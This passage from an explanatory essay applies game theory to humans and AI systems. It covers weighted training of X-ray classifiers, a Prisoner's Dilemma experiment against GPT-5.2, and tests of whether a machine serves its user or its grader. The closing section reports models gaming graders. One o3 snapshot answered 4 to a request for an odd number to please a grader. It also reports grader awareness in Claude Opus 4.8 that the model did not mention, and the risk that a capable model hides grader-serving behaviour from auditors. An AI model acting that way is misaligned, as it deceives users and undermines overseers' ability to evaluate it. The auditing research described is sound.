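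| **Pneumothorax (collapsed lung)** | 6.2% | 2.3% |
| **Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart)** | 4.5% | 0% |
| **Infiltration (a shadow on the lung)** | 1.4% | 0% |
| **Cats, in a standard set of photographs** | 27.3% | 0.1% |

Programs trained on the human's trade-off did worse even on the penalty they were trained to minimise. The effect on decisions was smaller, and zero in two cases, because a better probability often leads to the same classification.

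Autor and colleagues explain the result by dividing the machine's work into two tasks, *choosing* a diagnosis and *learning* to tell X-rays apart. The weights give the right incentive for choosing. If q is the probability of pneumonia given what the machine has learned, the prediction that minimises the weighted penalty is

99q / (99q + 1 − q).

To minimize its penalty, the machine should predict 92% for a patient with a 10% chance of pneumonia and 99% for a patient with a 50% chance. It can keep its penalty low by giving nearly everyone a high number, so it gains little from learning to distinguish these two patients. If all the weight were on pneumonia, it would do best to predict pneumonia every time without looking at the X-ray.

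The weights do harm only because the machine can't learn everything in the X-rays. A neural network learns imperfectly, in small steps that follow the slope of the penalty, and the weights flatten that slope over much of the range. Making all the weights larger would not help, because engineers would normally shrink the steps to compensate. Autor and colleagues think weighted training could still be the better method where the early learning is very easy.

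The common-payoff games in earlier sections avoid this problem because the machine can find its best response without using any resources. When learning takes resources, sharing the human's payoff differs from being trained on it. Autor and colleagues also consider that the trade-off may belong to the doctors who use the program, the hospital that buys it or the company that makes it.

### Do people play as the models assume?

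Most of the models assume that the human anticipates the machine's strategy and responds to it. In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) observed 234 people playing repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas for money. Three groups knowingly played against GPT-5.2, a language model from late 2025, and a fourth played against other participants. Each player earned 30 points if both cooperated and 17 if both defected. If only one defected, that player earned 37 and the other nothing. After every round, the game had an 80% chance of continuing.

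If the partner cooperates until the first defection and then always defects, cooperating throughout earns 30/0.2 = 150 points on average, while defecting from the start earns 37 + 0.8 × 17/0.2 = 105. Mutual cooperation is therefore an equilibrium, but so is permanent defection. A conversation can help the players settle on the better one.

| Partner and communication | Rounds in which participants cooperated |
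|---|---|
| **AI, no chat** | 49% |
| **AI, chat before the first round** | 84% |
| **AI, chat before every round** | 85% |
| **Human, chat before every round** | about 77% |

Several earlier studies found that people cooperate less with machines than with other people. Anwar and Georgalos did not find this when players could chat, though the AI's advantage over human partners was not statistically clear in the last three games. They had no human pairs without chat, so they cannot tell whether people who can't chat would cooperate less with the AI than with each other.

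People did cooperate differently with an AI than with a human. When they could chat before every round, an estimated 40% of those with a human partner played *tit-for-tat*, which copies the partner's previous move, but nobody with an AI partner did. The most common strategy with the AI was to cooperate whatever happened, which 40% of people used, compared with 15% of those with a human partner. These estimates are rough because cooperation seldom broke down, which left few chances to see who would retaliate.

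Someone who cooperates unconditionally treats a mixed-motive game as if the payoffs were shared. This did little harm against GPT-5.2, which nearly always opened by cooperating and rarely defected first, but a machine with other aims could exploit such a person. Hila describes a related harm to other people. Each user saves effort by not checking a machine's work, but if most users do this, shared standards of evidence decline, as in a Prisoner's Dilemma among the users.

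Other researchers have tried to replace the assumption of perfect rationality. In *Correlated Quantal Response Equilibrium*, Zhao, Jain and Subramanian (2026) imagine a mediator who privately recommends an action to each player. In the classical version, no player can gain by disobeying. Zhao and colleagues allow small gains from disobedience and then pick the most random pattern of play that meets this looser condition. Their model can describe players whose choices are linked, whereas the older *logit quantal response equilibrium* assumes that players err independently and make an error less often the more it would reduce their payoff.

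Zhao and colleagues fitted both models to twelve simple games. The new model's average error was 57% lower than the older one's for pairs of humans and 3% lower for pairs of AI models, but for mixed pairs the older model's error was 11% lower. No human in these data played against an AI, though. The researchers combined people's choices from a study published in 2008 with choices by six OpenAI models, as though the two were independent. The older model assumes independence, so its better fit is little evidence of how people and machines would play together.

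### Telling a cooperative machine from a strategic one

GPT-5.2's cooperation does not reveal its payoff either. A machine that cared about its partner's points would open by cooperating, but so would a selfish one that expected retaliation, because 150 is more than 105. The two kinds of machine would behave differently in a round that both players knew was the last, because the selfish one would gain 7 points by defecting on a cooperative partner.

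A test is informative only when the possible payoffs favour different actions. One way to arrange this is to change one party's payoff and leave the others alone. Suppose the taxi company begins to earn a large fee whenever its cars drive through the old town, and the taxi switches to that route. The passenger's payoff has not changed, so it cannot explain the switch. An investor could compare a robo-advisor's recommendations with and without a commission, much as the experiments on biased advice varied the machine's bias.

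These tests can fail if the machine recognises them as tests. When Højmark and colleagues stated the grader's preference in the prompt, some models treated the conflict between grader and user as a test. One sided with users because it expected graders to reward that. Partly for this reason, the researchers used training documents to change the models' beliefs.

A model's written reasoning sometimes shows which kind of game it is playing with its user. Asked for an odd number, one o3 snapshot noticed a stray note about a grader that rewarded even numbers, reasoned that it should satisfy the grader, and answered 4. But a model can also act on its beliefs about a grader without mentioning them. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the model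 wrote nothing about grading.

Auditors can practise on models whose aims they know. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) released one that exploits its graders' biases and hides this, so an auditing method that finds nothing wrong with the model has failed.

A negative result is harder to interpret with a new model. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training many times before the measurements became reliable. A grader gap of zero could mean that the model doesn't serve its grader, or only that it didn't learn the beliefs in the documents. A more capable model might also notice that someone had implanted the beliefs, and suppress the behaviour that would reveal that it serves its grader.
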